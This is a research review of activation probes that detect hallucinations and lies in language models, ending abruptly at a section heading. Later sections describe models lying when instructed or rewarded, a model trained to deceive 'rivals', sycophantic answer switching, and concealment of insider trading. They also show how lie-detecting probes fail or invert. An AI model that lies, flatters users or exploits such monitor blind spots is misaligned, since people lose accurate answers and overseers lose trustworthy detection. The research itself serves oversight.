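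Developers may be able to reuse annotations of one model's answers to train a probe for another model. A LoRA probe on one model usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of its normal performance when it was tested on another model's answers. Training the probe for Mistral-Small-24B on Llama-3.1-8B's answers instead of Mistral's own changed the AUROC by no more than 0.02.

LoRA adapters that run inside the model generating the text change what it writes. Without any constraint, they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for changes in the model's next-token probabilities brought the score back to 71.2%, and the detector had an AUROC of 0.89. A plain linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, had an AUROC of 0.85.

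### What "real-time" means in these experiments

The AUROCs in the table come from finished answers. Each token would get the same score during generation, but the evaluation used entity boundaries that the annotation had already marked and ignored scores everywhere else. A live monitor has to handle the scores on every token. On MATH, the researchers took the highest score in the whole solution, which doesn't test whether the probe finds where a mistake is.

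One test monitored the model during generation on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Software stopped the model and substituted "I don't know" as soon as the probe's score for any token passed a threshold. Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and answered 27.9% of those correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and answered 50.4% of those correctly. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9%, and correct answers from 21% to 10%. The probe was useful during generation, but it suppressed more than half of the correct answers. Because the answers were short, the test gives little evidence about false alarms in long ones.

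Some later papers make similar claims with less evidence. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, using the same kind of annotated data. They report that AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on LongFact and from 0.83 to 0.92 on TriviaQA. They describe the method as real-time but don't report testing it during generation. Their results also look unreliable, so they are not a good reason to prefer a neural network. AUROC and accuracy are identical to four decimal places in every row, which is very unlikely for two different measures. They also report an AUROC of 0.30 for perplexity on TriviaQA, far worse than guessing, while Obeso and colleagues found 0.81 and 0.90 for their two main models.

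Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues point out that activations exist before the next token does, so a probe could in principle raise an alarm early. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), however, each of their five probes uses the activations from the whole answer, up to 96 tokens. The probes run in under 7 milliseconds per answer, which may be fast enough for live use, but they still need the complete answer, and the researchers don't claim to have solved early detection.

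*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. Its detector looks for claims that a source document doesn't support, using 33 features from the text and from two other language models, but not the writing model's activations. Itkin trained several classifiers on the same features, with ten random seeds each. Logistic regression on single tokens had an AUROC of 0.730. A recurrent network, which carries information from token to token, scored 0.802 when it read only forwards and 0.840 when it read in both directions.

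The difference of 0.038 is a rough estimate of what this detector gains from seeing later text. The forward-only score still uses information that is unavailable during generation. Some features describe the whole sentence, and another gives the token's relative position in the answer, which depends on the answer's final length. Itkin leaves detection during generation to future work.

### Turning token scores into an alarm

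A token probe produces one score per token, but a reader needs a decision about whether to trust the answer. Let s_t be the suspicion score at token t. Software can combine the scores of an answer with T tokens in several ways:

- **Last score:** s_T
- **Mean:** (s_1 + … + s_T) / T
- **Maximum:** the highest of s_1 to s_T
- **Running maximum:** the highest of s_1 to s_t, updated as each token arrives

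Using only the probe's last score is simple, but it can miss a false statement near the beginning of the answer, especially if the probe flags only the false words. That score is also unavailable until the answer ends.

Averaging scores across tokens dilutes isolated errors. If one false word in a 200-token answer scores 0.9 and every other token scores 0.05, the mean is 0.054, barely above the 0.05 of an answer with no errors. Averages are better suited to properties that affect a whole answer, which is why some deception probes use them.

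The maximum would be 0.9 in this example, so it suits isolated errors. However, a single spuriously high score makes it misleading, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found with probes trained only on last tokens. Taking the maximum makes sense only if the probe has been trained to give ordinary words low scores.

The running maximum is the highest token score so far. It can't fall, so it passes a threshold at the first token whose score does, and at the end of the answer it equals the maximum over the whole answer. With the same threshold, the running maximum and the final maximum therefore flag exactly the same answers, so a threshold chosen from the maxima of finished answers is also valid during generation. This isn't true of a running mean, which can pass the threshold early in an answer and later fall below it.

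### False alarms in a long answer

The more tokens a monitor checks, the more chances it has to raise a false alarm. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1% of the tokens in true text. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 200-token answer is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So a false-alarm rate that sounds low would interrupt about 87% of entirely true answers. To reduce that share to 1%, the rate per token would have to be about 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 tokens.

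False alarms also accumulate when the monitor checks only entities. In Llama-3.3-70B's LongFact answers, Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probe caught 72% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. If an answer contains 20 supported entities and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

False alarms in real text are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring tokens have similar contexts. Correlation keeps the average at two flagged tokens per 200-token answer but concentrates them in fewer answers. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing at the next token, so an average run lasts ten tokens. The chance of at least one false alarm in an answer then falls to about 19%. In the extreme case where a probe flags either every token of an answer or none, the chance is 1%.

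Correlation between errors can also raise the false-alarm rate per answer. If every answer contained exactly two errors, every answer would set off an alarm. A 1% error rate per token is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate per answer anywhere from 1% to 100%.

Itkin measured how strongly hallucinated tokens cluster in RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on source documents. After a hallucinated token, the next one was also hallucinated 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a supported token. But these rates describe the labels, and a probe's false alarms could cluster more or less than the hallucinations do.

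Setting the threshold on whole responses is better because it requires no assumption about correlation. Researchers can collect responses that contain no false statements, run the probe on every token, and record the highest score in each response. If they have 1,000 responses and accept false alarms in 1% of them, they choose the score that only ten responses exceed. The true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6% with a sample of this size.

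The responses used to choose the threshold should resemble those the monitor will run on, particularly in length, since a longer response has more chances to produce a high score. A threshold chosen on one-sentence answers would raise too many alarms on essays. Long responses without any errors may be rare, and those that exist may cover unusually easy topics, so researchers could also use responses with some errors and count only the alarms that fall outside the false statements.

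### The delay between a false word and its detection

If a statement becomes false at token t* and the monitor first raises an alarm at token τ, the delay is τ − t* tokens. The probe can't score a token until the software has picked it, so even an alarm with zero delay comes after the model has generated the false word. The software can still keep the reader from seeing that word by holding back each token until the probe has scored it.

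Some delay is often unavoidable, because later words can change what a statement means, and a long name may become recognisably wrong only at its last token. The way the software combines token scores can add much more. Suppose a model writes 100 true tokens that each score 0.05, then starts a false passage in which every token scores 0.9. With a threshold of 0.3, a running maximum raises an alarm at the first false token, but a running mean raises one only at the 42nd. If the false passage had begun after ten true tokens, the running mean would have raised the alarm at the fifth false token. Averaging over a short window of recent tokens would make the delay independent of how much the model had already written.

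How many high scores a monitor should wait for also depends on the type of signal. Snel and Oh found in 2025, according to Itkin, that token entropy detected the first token of a hallucination in RAGTruth with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but was close to guessing on the tokens that followed. A monitor that required several high scores in a row would discard most of that signal. For a probe whose scores stay high throughout a false statement, waiting for a second or third high score could remove many false alarms while delaying correct ones by only a few tokens.

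Obeso and colleagues don't report how long after an error the alarm comes, but their evaluation on long answers limits this delay. A high score counts only if it occurs within the entity, and in a sample from Llama-3.1-8B, half the entities had no more than five tokens and 90% had no more than 13. For the entities the probe catches, the alarm therefore usually comes within a few tokens of the error. Averaging the delay over only the caught entities would make a detector look better if it missed all the difficult cases. A fairer measure is the share of all false statements that the monitor catches within, say, five tokens, at a fixed rate of false alarms per response.

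Forecasts complicate this measure because they can raise an alarm before the model has written anything false. If the software then stops the model, nobody can tell whether the answer would have been false. Researchers can avoid this by recording when the alarm sounds and letting the model finish.

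## Sentences written by others and the model's own mistakes

A truth probe trained on text supplied to a model can fail on text the model writes itself, even when every answer is complete, because the probe may have learned to rely on a feature that doesn't separate true from false in the model's own writing.

### Unlikely errors and likely ones

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made most of the false statements by replacing a value in a true one with a value from a random row of a table. This produced sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", which a capable language model would hardly ever write.

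The mistakes a model writes are usually text it assigns a fairly high probability, and Azaria and Mitchell explain how they can arise even when the model has learned the fact. The model can't revise a token after generating it. If it has written "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of", it can't finish the sentence correctly, because the town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom. "Niger" is then a likely next word. The activations may still contain information that Tiztoutine is in Morocco, so a probe could in principle detect the error.

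A different problem arises if the model has written "Tiztoutine has a population of" but never learned the number. Any number it writes next is a guess. A probe might detect that the model is guessing, but not whether the guess is correct, because nothing in the activations distinguishes a right guess from a wrong one.

As a simplified example, suppose a probe's score is the sum of a truth signal and a plausibility signal. In the template data, true statements score 1 + 1 = 2 and false ones score 0 + 0 = 0, so a threshold of 1 separates them perfectly. The model's own falsehoods are plausible, so they score 0 + 1 = 1, exactly at the threshold. If all the model's sentences are equally plausible, raising the threshold to 1.5 separates true from false again. If plausibility varies, a false sentence might score 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 and a true one 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. No threshold can classify both correctly,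 because the false sentence scores higher. When the model doesn't know the fact, the truth signal is also missing.

### SAPLMA on template statements

Azaria and Mitchell's probe, SAPLMA, is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It reads the activations of one layer of the language model at the last token and outputs the probability that a statement is true, so a low score indicates a likely falsehood. Its training data are 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts, and the other statements came from tables.

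Azaria and Mitchell always trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Average accuracy was 83% for Llama 2-7B, using layer 16, and 71% for OPT-6.7B, an older model, using layer 20. The same network trained on the outputs of BERT, a much smaller language model, reached only 54%, so the wording of a statement seems to be a poor guide to its truth on a new topic. OPT also scored 54% when shown a few labelled examples and asked to classify the next statement.

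Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment with 20 probes per layer. The original code picked the false values at random without a fixed seed, so they couldn't recreate the statements and reused the published ones. At the best layers, their averages were within 0.2 percentage points of the original averages.

### 245 sentences written by OPT

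To test SAPLMA on a model's own text, Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7B a true statement that wasn't in the training data and let it write the next sentence, always taking the most probable token. After they removed sentences that made no factual claim, 245 remained. Three people checked these against the web and agreed on almost 98% of the labels. Slightly under half of the sentences were true.

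The probes for this test were trained on all six topics but on none of OPT's sentences. The table shows Servedio and colleagues' results from repeating the test. For the reset threshold, they chose the best cutoff using some of the generated sentences and measured accuracy on the rest, as Azaria and Mitchell had done with a 30/70 split.

| Layer | Template statements (%) | Generated, threshold 0.5 (%) | Generated, reset threshold (%) | Generated, AUROC |
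|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 64.7 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 66.7 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 69.3 | 62.1 | 69.7 | 0.75 |
| 28 | 66.2 | 64.1 | 72.0 | 0.77 |
| 32 (last) | 64.4 | 64.1 | 72.6 | 0.77 |

At layer 28, the main problem was the threshold. Moving it from 0.5 to an average of 0.83 raised accuracy from 64.1% to 72.0%, which is higher than the same layer's accuracy on template statements. There is no sign that this layer ranks OPT's own sentences any worse. If the scores of true and false sentences follow normal distributions with equal spread, and there are equally many of each, the best accuracy that an AUROC allows is

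accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUROC of 0.77 this gives about 70%, so the reset threshold recovered everything that the ranking made possible.

Layer 20 did get somewhat worse at ranking true sentences above false ones. Its 71.1% accuracy on template statements corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78 by the same formula, but its measured AUROC on the generated sentences was 0.72. Resetting the threshold raised its accuracy there to only 66.7%. A researcher who chose the layer on template statements would therefore have picked layer 20 and lost about five points of accuracy, even with a good threshold. Azaria and Mitchell found the same change in the best layer and had no explanation for it.

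The threshold had to rise because the probe labeled too many sentences as true, including about 70% of OPT's sentences in the original experiment. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that it labels anything plausible as true, which fits the example above. The BERT classifier also needed a much higher threshold, 0.94 in the original experiment and 0.79 in the repetition. BERT had no access to OPT's activations, so at least part of the shift must come from the sentences, which look different from the templates.

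These results come from only about 170 sentences, the number left after choosing the threshold, so an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Some of the labels are also debatable. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

### More plausible falsehoods in the same templates

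Servedio and colleagues wanted false statements that a model might actually write. They measured plausibility by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For each true statement, they put every alternative value from the table into the same template and computed the perplexity of each version. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model knew it. They drew a false version from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one, favouring the most plausible. For "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", the original dataset had the false symbol Cs, and the new method chose Tm.

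The resulting sets are small, with about 1,600 statements for each model. Probes trained on the original data averaged 74% accuracy on the new statements for Llama 2-7B and 65% for OPT, compared with 83% and 72% on the original statements about the same five topics. For Llama, accuracy stayed around 90% on statements about cities but fell from 79% to 58% on statements about animals. The animal result is based on only 116 statements.

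Servedio and colleagues emphasise that the choice of training dataset made little difference, and they conclude that the probes generalise. But accuracy fell by seven to nine points between the two test sets, even though they had removed the facts that the model seemed least likely to know, which should have made the task easier. Because they report accuracy at a fixed threshold, the threshold could again explain some of the loss.

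### The model's own answers to trivia questions

Their other dataset doesn't use templates. They asked each model every question in part of TriviaQA ten times, had GPT-4o mini compare the answers with the reference answer, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. This gave around 5,000 sentences per model, such as "Guinevere was married to Arthur" (true) and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere" (false).

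SAPLMA did poorly on these sentences, even when it learned from other answers by the same model. Servedio and colleagues trained it on questions from 13 of 14 quiz websites and tested it on the remaining one. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 59% for Llama and 58% for OPT. Tuning the threshold didn't help, so here the probe ranks true and false sentences poorly. By the formula above, 59% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63. Probes trained on the template statements did about as badly. On answers to TruthfulQA and to SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, probes trained on the models' own answers mostly performed close to chance.

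A few individual predictions suggest that the probe was responding to phrasing. For Llama, "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" received a truth score of 0.79, and the false version with cow's milk received 0.85. Rewording the true sentence as "The milk of sheep is used to make 'Roquefort Cheese'" lowered its score to 0.49.

Servedio and colleagues selected questions in a way that makes this a demanding test. Each question contributes about as many true answers as false ones, so the probe can't score well by recognising hard questions, as it could in many other experiments. The researchers also assume that a model that answers a question correctly half the time knows the answer but tends to hallucinate. However, a model that is guessing between Arthur and Lancelot would often pass the same filter. With two equally likely candidates and ten attempts, it gets exactly five right about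 a quarter of the time, more often than any other number. For such questions, the activations might contain no information about which answer is true.

Their dataset also stores the answers without the questions. If the researchers fed the answers to the model in that form, the activations differed from those during generation, which also depended on the question and ten sample answers in the prompt.

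So these results are strong evidence against SAPLMA on two older models, but weaker evidence that probes can't detect a model's own mistakes. The probes of Gekhman and colleagues, trained mostly on newer models' own answers, did well at ranking answers to the same question. Another reason OPT's 245 sentences were an easier test is that they weren't competing answers to the same questions, so a probe could score better by using any general difference between the claims OPT gets right and those it gets wrong.

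### Edited and sampled hallucinations

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) compares invented errors with real ones more directly. It uses "hallucination" for anything that the source material in the prompt doesn't support, even if it is true. Missing knowledge is less of a problem in this setup because the prompt contains the information the model needs.

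Llama-2-13B summarised news articles, replied in conversations using a given fact, and described restaurants from lists of their attributes. Annotators marked the shortest passages that would have to change to make each response fit its source. Each response got three annotations, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators had marked it. Including edited examples, the dataset contains more than 15,000 annotated responses.

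The edited examples differ from the sampled ones in more than their errors. For summaries, CH-Wang and colleagues used an existing dataset in which people had inserted mistakes into human-written summaries. For the other tasks, they kept the human-written response and changed its source. For example, one response calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, and they changed the source to describe him as one of the least well known. The responses without errors in this set are also human-written.

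Their probe takes a weighted average of the activations over the whole response at each layer, then combines the predictions from all layers. The table shows F1 scores for detecting responses that contain a hallucination.

| Task | Train sampled, test sampled | Train edited, test sampled | Guessing, test sampled | Train sampled, test edited | Train edited, test edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
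| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

F1 depends on how common hallucinations are, so the guessing column gives a baseline, the highest F1 that random guessing can reach. On restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on edited errors scored 0.99 on other edited errors but no better than guessing on the model's own errors. In conversations it did slightly better than guessing. It kept much more of its advantage on summaries, even though CH-Wang and colleagues had fewer than half as many edited summaries as sampled ones. They matched the training set sizes for the other tasks, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the weaker results there.

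Probes trained on sampled errors worked well on edited conversations and restaurant descriptions, probably because the edited errors are more blatant. A probe that can detect subtle mistakes can detect these too.

The summaries are an exception. Half of the edited summaries contain errors, so flagging every one would give an F1 of 0.67, but the probe scored 0.17. If at least half of the summaries it flagged did contain errors, it caught only about one in ten of those that did. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the two sets of summaries may have used different definitions of an error. Another possibility is a misplaced threshold, which F1 can't distinguish from poor ranking. After training on sentences by Llama, the probe might have scored nearly everything written by people below the threshold for an error.

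A probe can detect one model's errors from another model's activations. CH-Wang and colleagues fed the 13-billion-parameter model's responses to Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, trained probes on the activations of those two models, and found no significant difference in detection. Similarly, Obeso and colleagues found that entity probes transfer well between models.

### Unfamiliar wording

Phrasing affected SAPLMA's scores for the Roquefort sentences, and either that probe or the model's activations could be at fault. A study from Meta, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), examined the activations. The researchers took true and false statements from four datasets and made their wording less familiar without changing the facts. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of the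 film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated statements, which reverses the labels.

For each altered version, new probes were trained on the altered text and tested on more of it, which rules out a mismatch between training and testing as the cause of a drop in AUROC. A drop means that true and false statements have become harder to separate in the model's activations, at least for the two kinds of probe used, one linear and one similar to SAPLMA.

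On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as perplexity rose in all four model families and all four datasets. The decline was just as steep for exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since the paper gives standardised slopes of −1.76 and −0.53 for what appears to be the same model, dataset and kind of probe. Translation was an exception, since it reduced AUROC sharply without raising perplexity. Negation had almost no effect.

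These results don't explain why SAPLMA failed on answers to trivia questions. A model's own sentences are usually familiar in wording, so by this account it should be relatively easy to separate the true ones from the false. Haller and colleagues identify a different risk, that a probe may become less accurate when a model writes in an unusual style or another language. Retraining on text in that style would restore only part of the lost accuracy. But typos and Yoda's word order are rare in model output, so translation is probably the most relevant test for a monitor.

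### What the remedies cost

Resetting the threshold is the easiest remedy. Azaria and Mitchell used about 74 labelled sentences to do this, and the gain at layer 28 was about seven or eight points in both the original experiment and the repetition. With so few sentences, the threshold is imprecise. At layer 28, it averaged 0.88 in the original experiment and 0.83 in the repetition. Resetting also can't help if the probe no longer ranks true statements above false ones, as happened with the trivia answers.

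Another option is to keep using supplied text but make it more varied. Liu and colleagues trained on more than 40 datasets and found that ten examples from each worked about as well as 800. Around 400 labelled examples could therefore be enough, and many already exist in public datasets. But their false answers were wrong options from multiple-choice tests, altered attributes, or answers that GPT models had written to sound convincing, so their 70% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks does not show how well the probes detect the probed model's own mistakes.

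Servedio and colleagues' perplexity method needs no new labels, because a table determines which statements are true. Training on the more plausible falsehoods it produces raised Llama's average on similar statements from 74% to 77% at layer 16, but lowered the average at most other layers. It made little difference for OPT at the best layer. The new training set was less than a third the size of the old one, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

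Training on sampled answers addresses the difference. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, it raised F1 on sampled responses by 9 points for summaries, 11 for conversations and 19 for restaurant descriptions. Azaria and Mitchell also expected it to give much higher accuracy, but avoided it because they wanted to know whether a probe could detect truth without learning which kinds of sentence a model tends to get wrong, although that information is useful for a practical monitor. The disappointing trivia results show that training on sampled answers doesn't always work, at least with SAPLMA and older models.

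Labeling sampled answers takes a lot of work because someone has to look for errors that nobody inserted on purpose. Only 28% of Llama's summaries contained a hallucination, so finding 1,000 such summaries means checking about 3,600, or nearly 11,000 readings with three annotators each. The readers also disagree. A professional annotator who had studied the training labels scored an F1 of only 0.55 on the summaries, compared with 0.75 for the probe. Servedio and colleagues avoided most of this work by having a language model compare answers with reference answers, but that works only for questions that already have them. Creating errors by editing can also be laborious. CH-Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to alter the source facts for the conversations, and had to correct so much by hand that they called the process inefficient.

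Training on shortened answers doesn't remove the difference between supplied text and the model's own. Chen and colleagues, for example, applied Random Peek to TruthfulQA answers that the probed model hadn't written. Every prefix of such an answer is also supplied text, and an error that is implausible to the model remains equally implausible when the answer is cut just after it. The training data therefore includes unfinished answers but no examples of the model's own mistakes. Cutting answers sampled from the model at random points would provide both, but researchers would still need to label the full answers.

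## Falsehoods the model is asked or rewarded to tell

A model can write something false even when it could have given the correct answer. A user may have told it to, it may be playing a character, or its training may have rewarded the falsehood. Some truth probes detect these falsehoods, but others rate them as more truthful than honest answers, even though the activations may still contain the correct answer.

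### Mistakes, roles and lies

A model lies when it states something it represents as false, and makes an honest mistake when it states a falsehood it represents as true or guesses wrong. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. It is a behavioural definition and doesn't assume that models have beliefs in the way people do. By this definition, "I do not know the answer" can be honest after one question and a lie after another, so the words alone don't always reveal a lie.

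Role-played falsehoods are harder to classify. If a user asks a model to answer as a medieval physician and it recommends bleeding for a fever, the answer may not deceive anyone. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, still count such answers as lies because the reader gets the same misinformation whatever the reason for it. They compare each answer with what the same model consistently states as an ordinary assistant, so a probe that tracks what the character believes fails their test.

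Role-play seems to change what a model writes much more than what it represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B false statements that a historical figure would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning the model to play such characters raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. Fine-tuning that made a model broadly misaligned raised the scores of false statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities by 0.28.

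A probe should therefore still flag most role-played falsehoods, but by a narrower margin than the 0.05 suggests. After fine-tuning, these plausible errors scored 0.43 on average, and true statements that the characters would also have accepted scored 0.86.

### Three labels that usually agree

Suppose a user asks, "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" A probe that reads the end of the prompt could track the answer the model represents as true, the answer it was instructed to give, or the answer it is about to give.

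| Situation | Represented as true | Called for by the instructions | About to be given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, correct answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | No | Yes | No |
| Told to lie, or to play someone who is wrong, and complies | Yes | No | No |
| Told to lie, but answers correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lies without being told to | Yes | Yes | No |

Ordinary factual training data consist almost entirely of cases like the top row, so training on them doesn't determine which of the three a probe learns. When a user asks for a fact, a true statement also follows the request, and the model usually assigns it a higher probability than a false one. Probes that read finished statements have the same problem. The table also shows that a probe could perfectly track what the model represents as true and still miss a false statement that the model represents as true.

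In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models factual statements and told them to judge the statements either truthfully or deceptively. For simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's verdicts matched the facts 97% of the time under the truthful instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. The researchers also trained probes to predict whether the model was about to answer "True" or "False". Probes at the last token before the verdict did this well in both conditions.

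Long and colleagues take this as evidence that the model keeps its factual signal while lying. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction. If a model nearly always lies, reversing the sign of a probe that predicts the model's verdict gives a probe that predicts the truth, so the result can't show whether the probe detects the truth or the verdict.

### Training on instructions to deceive

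In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes directly on deception. According to von Klinski and colleagues, one of these probes was trained on true scientific facts, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on the individual tokens of each fact except the last five, and averaged over the response tokens when testing. The models were given the training text but wrote the test responses themselves, in situations such as concealing insider trading. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the probes' AUROC on strategic deception as 0.96 to 0.999.

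The scores are excellent for such different situations. However, every sentence used to train that probe was true, so the labels recorded only which instruction came before the sentence. The probe could have learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to deceive, and it might then miss lies the model was not told to tell.

Even when the model writes the training responses itself, the instruction is an imperfect label for lying. Let d_h be the share of responses that are lies when the model is told to be honest, and d_d the share when it is told to deceive. If both instructions are equally common, the label is right for this share of the responses:

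½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

With lying rates of 2% and 80%, predicting lies from the instruction alone is 89% accurate. If the model always obeys, the accuracy is 100%, but then the data can't separate lying from following the instruction.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was instructed to tell with lies it told spontaneously in scenarios that gave it an incentive to lie. The model wrote all the responses. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that has learned to detect them can easily detect instructed lies. Labelling may also contribute to the asymmetry, because a language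 model labelled the spontaneous responses by their content, while the instructed ones were labelled according to the prompt.

The spontaneous lies were barely detectable before the model began to answer. The AUROC was only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, compared with 0.981 on the response tokens. The prompt contained the incentive to lie whether or not the model then lied, so it gave a probe little basis for predicting a lie. A monitor would have to use the response tokens to catch such lies.

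### Pleasing an expert, and telling the truth when asked not to

Ying and colleagues tested factual probes on answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had changed to please its user. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an invented biography of a user who had relevant expertise and favoured a particular answer. The model switched from its original answer to the user's in 8.5% of cases. They counted these sampled answers as lies and compared them with cases where the user's preferred answer matched the model's own. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing, although they scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on.

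Chat training may be part of the cause. Probes trained on factual statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 on these answers in the 70B base model (the version before chat training), but only 0.62 in the chat model.

The probes also scored about 0.55 on a set of supplied statements that followed a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies here because they went against the request. This reverses all the labels, so a perfect detector of factual falsehood would score 0. A score of 0.55 means that the probes' outputs didn't consistently match either the facts or the request.

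When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of statement together, it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on narrow data miss it. But this probe has to classify true statements as lies after the request for dishonesty and as honest elsewhere, so it can't be detecting factual truth alone. Because its training data included labelled examples of every kind of lie tested, the result shows that one direction can fit several known kinds of lie, but not that it would detect a new one.

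### A probe that ranks nearly every pair backwards

Jayabahu designed a game in which the system prompt states whether an access flag is 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Each prompt assigns random letters to the two values, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting a particular letter. The probes read the last token of the prompt, so they use neither answers the model generates nor answers supplied to it.

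With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. Training a probe to predict one is therefore exactly the same as training it to predict the other. With rivals they are always opposite, so for any probe trained only on allies:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

At the final layer, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts, averaged over three training runs, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true value as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the flag's true value. The mixed training set was about twice as large, and Jayabahu didn't compare sets of equal size, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement.

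Training only on honest situations doesn't always produce an inverted probe. In the models where the final-layer probe inverted, probes trained on allies at earlier layers often ranked the true values perfectly. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same value whatever the flag was, and their final-layer probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. The ally data can't be used to predict whether a probe will invert.

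In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without any reward training. New probes, each fitted on ally prompts for one wording, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival prompts. A single probe, fitted on one reference wording and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new probe and the unchanged one were both 100% accurate on held-back ally prompts but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rival prompts, so a developer with only honest examples couldn't have known which to use.

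Because the prompt states the flag's value, a probe could be reading a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed-trained probe on an instructed Gemma-2-9B did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But Jayabahu couldn't train a model to lie reliably in this version, so the perfect recovery from a reward-trained model that lies consistently comes only from the easier task, where the prompt states the value.

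### What a chat template changes

A probe can also fail because its training statements had no chat template around them. In the simplest case, the template adds the same vector c to every activation. The probe's score before the sigmoid then becomes

w·(h + c) + b = (w·h + b) + w·c

Every score shifts by the same amount, w·c, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. Suppose true statements average +2 and false ones −2, with a threshold of 0. If w·c is −3, the averages become −1 and −5, and the probe will classify most true statements as false. Lowering the threshold by 3 corrects this, much as resetting it did for sentences written by OPT.

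Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the template shifts the scores but not the truth direction. This is roughly true at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, although a constant shift can't explain why the AUROC there was lower than the figure of about 0.98 on raw text. It isn't true at layers 24 to 30, where probes trained on raw text stopped working inside the template, a failure that no change of threshold can correct.

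### Eight probes tested on role-play

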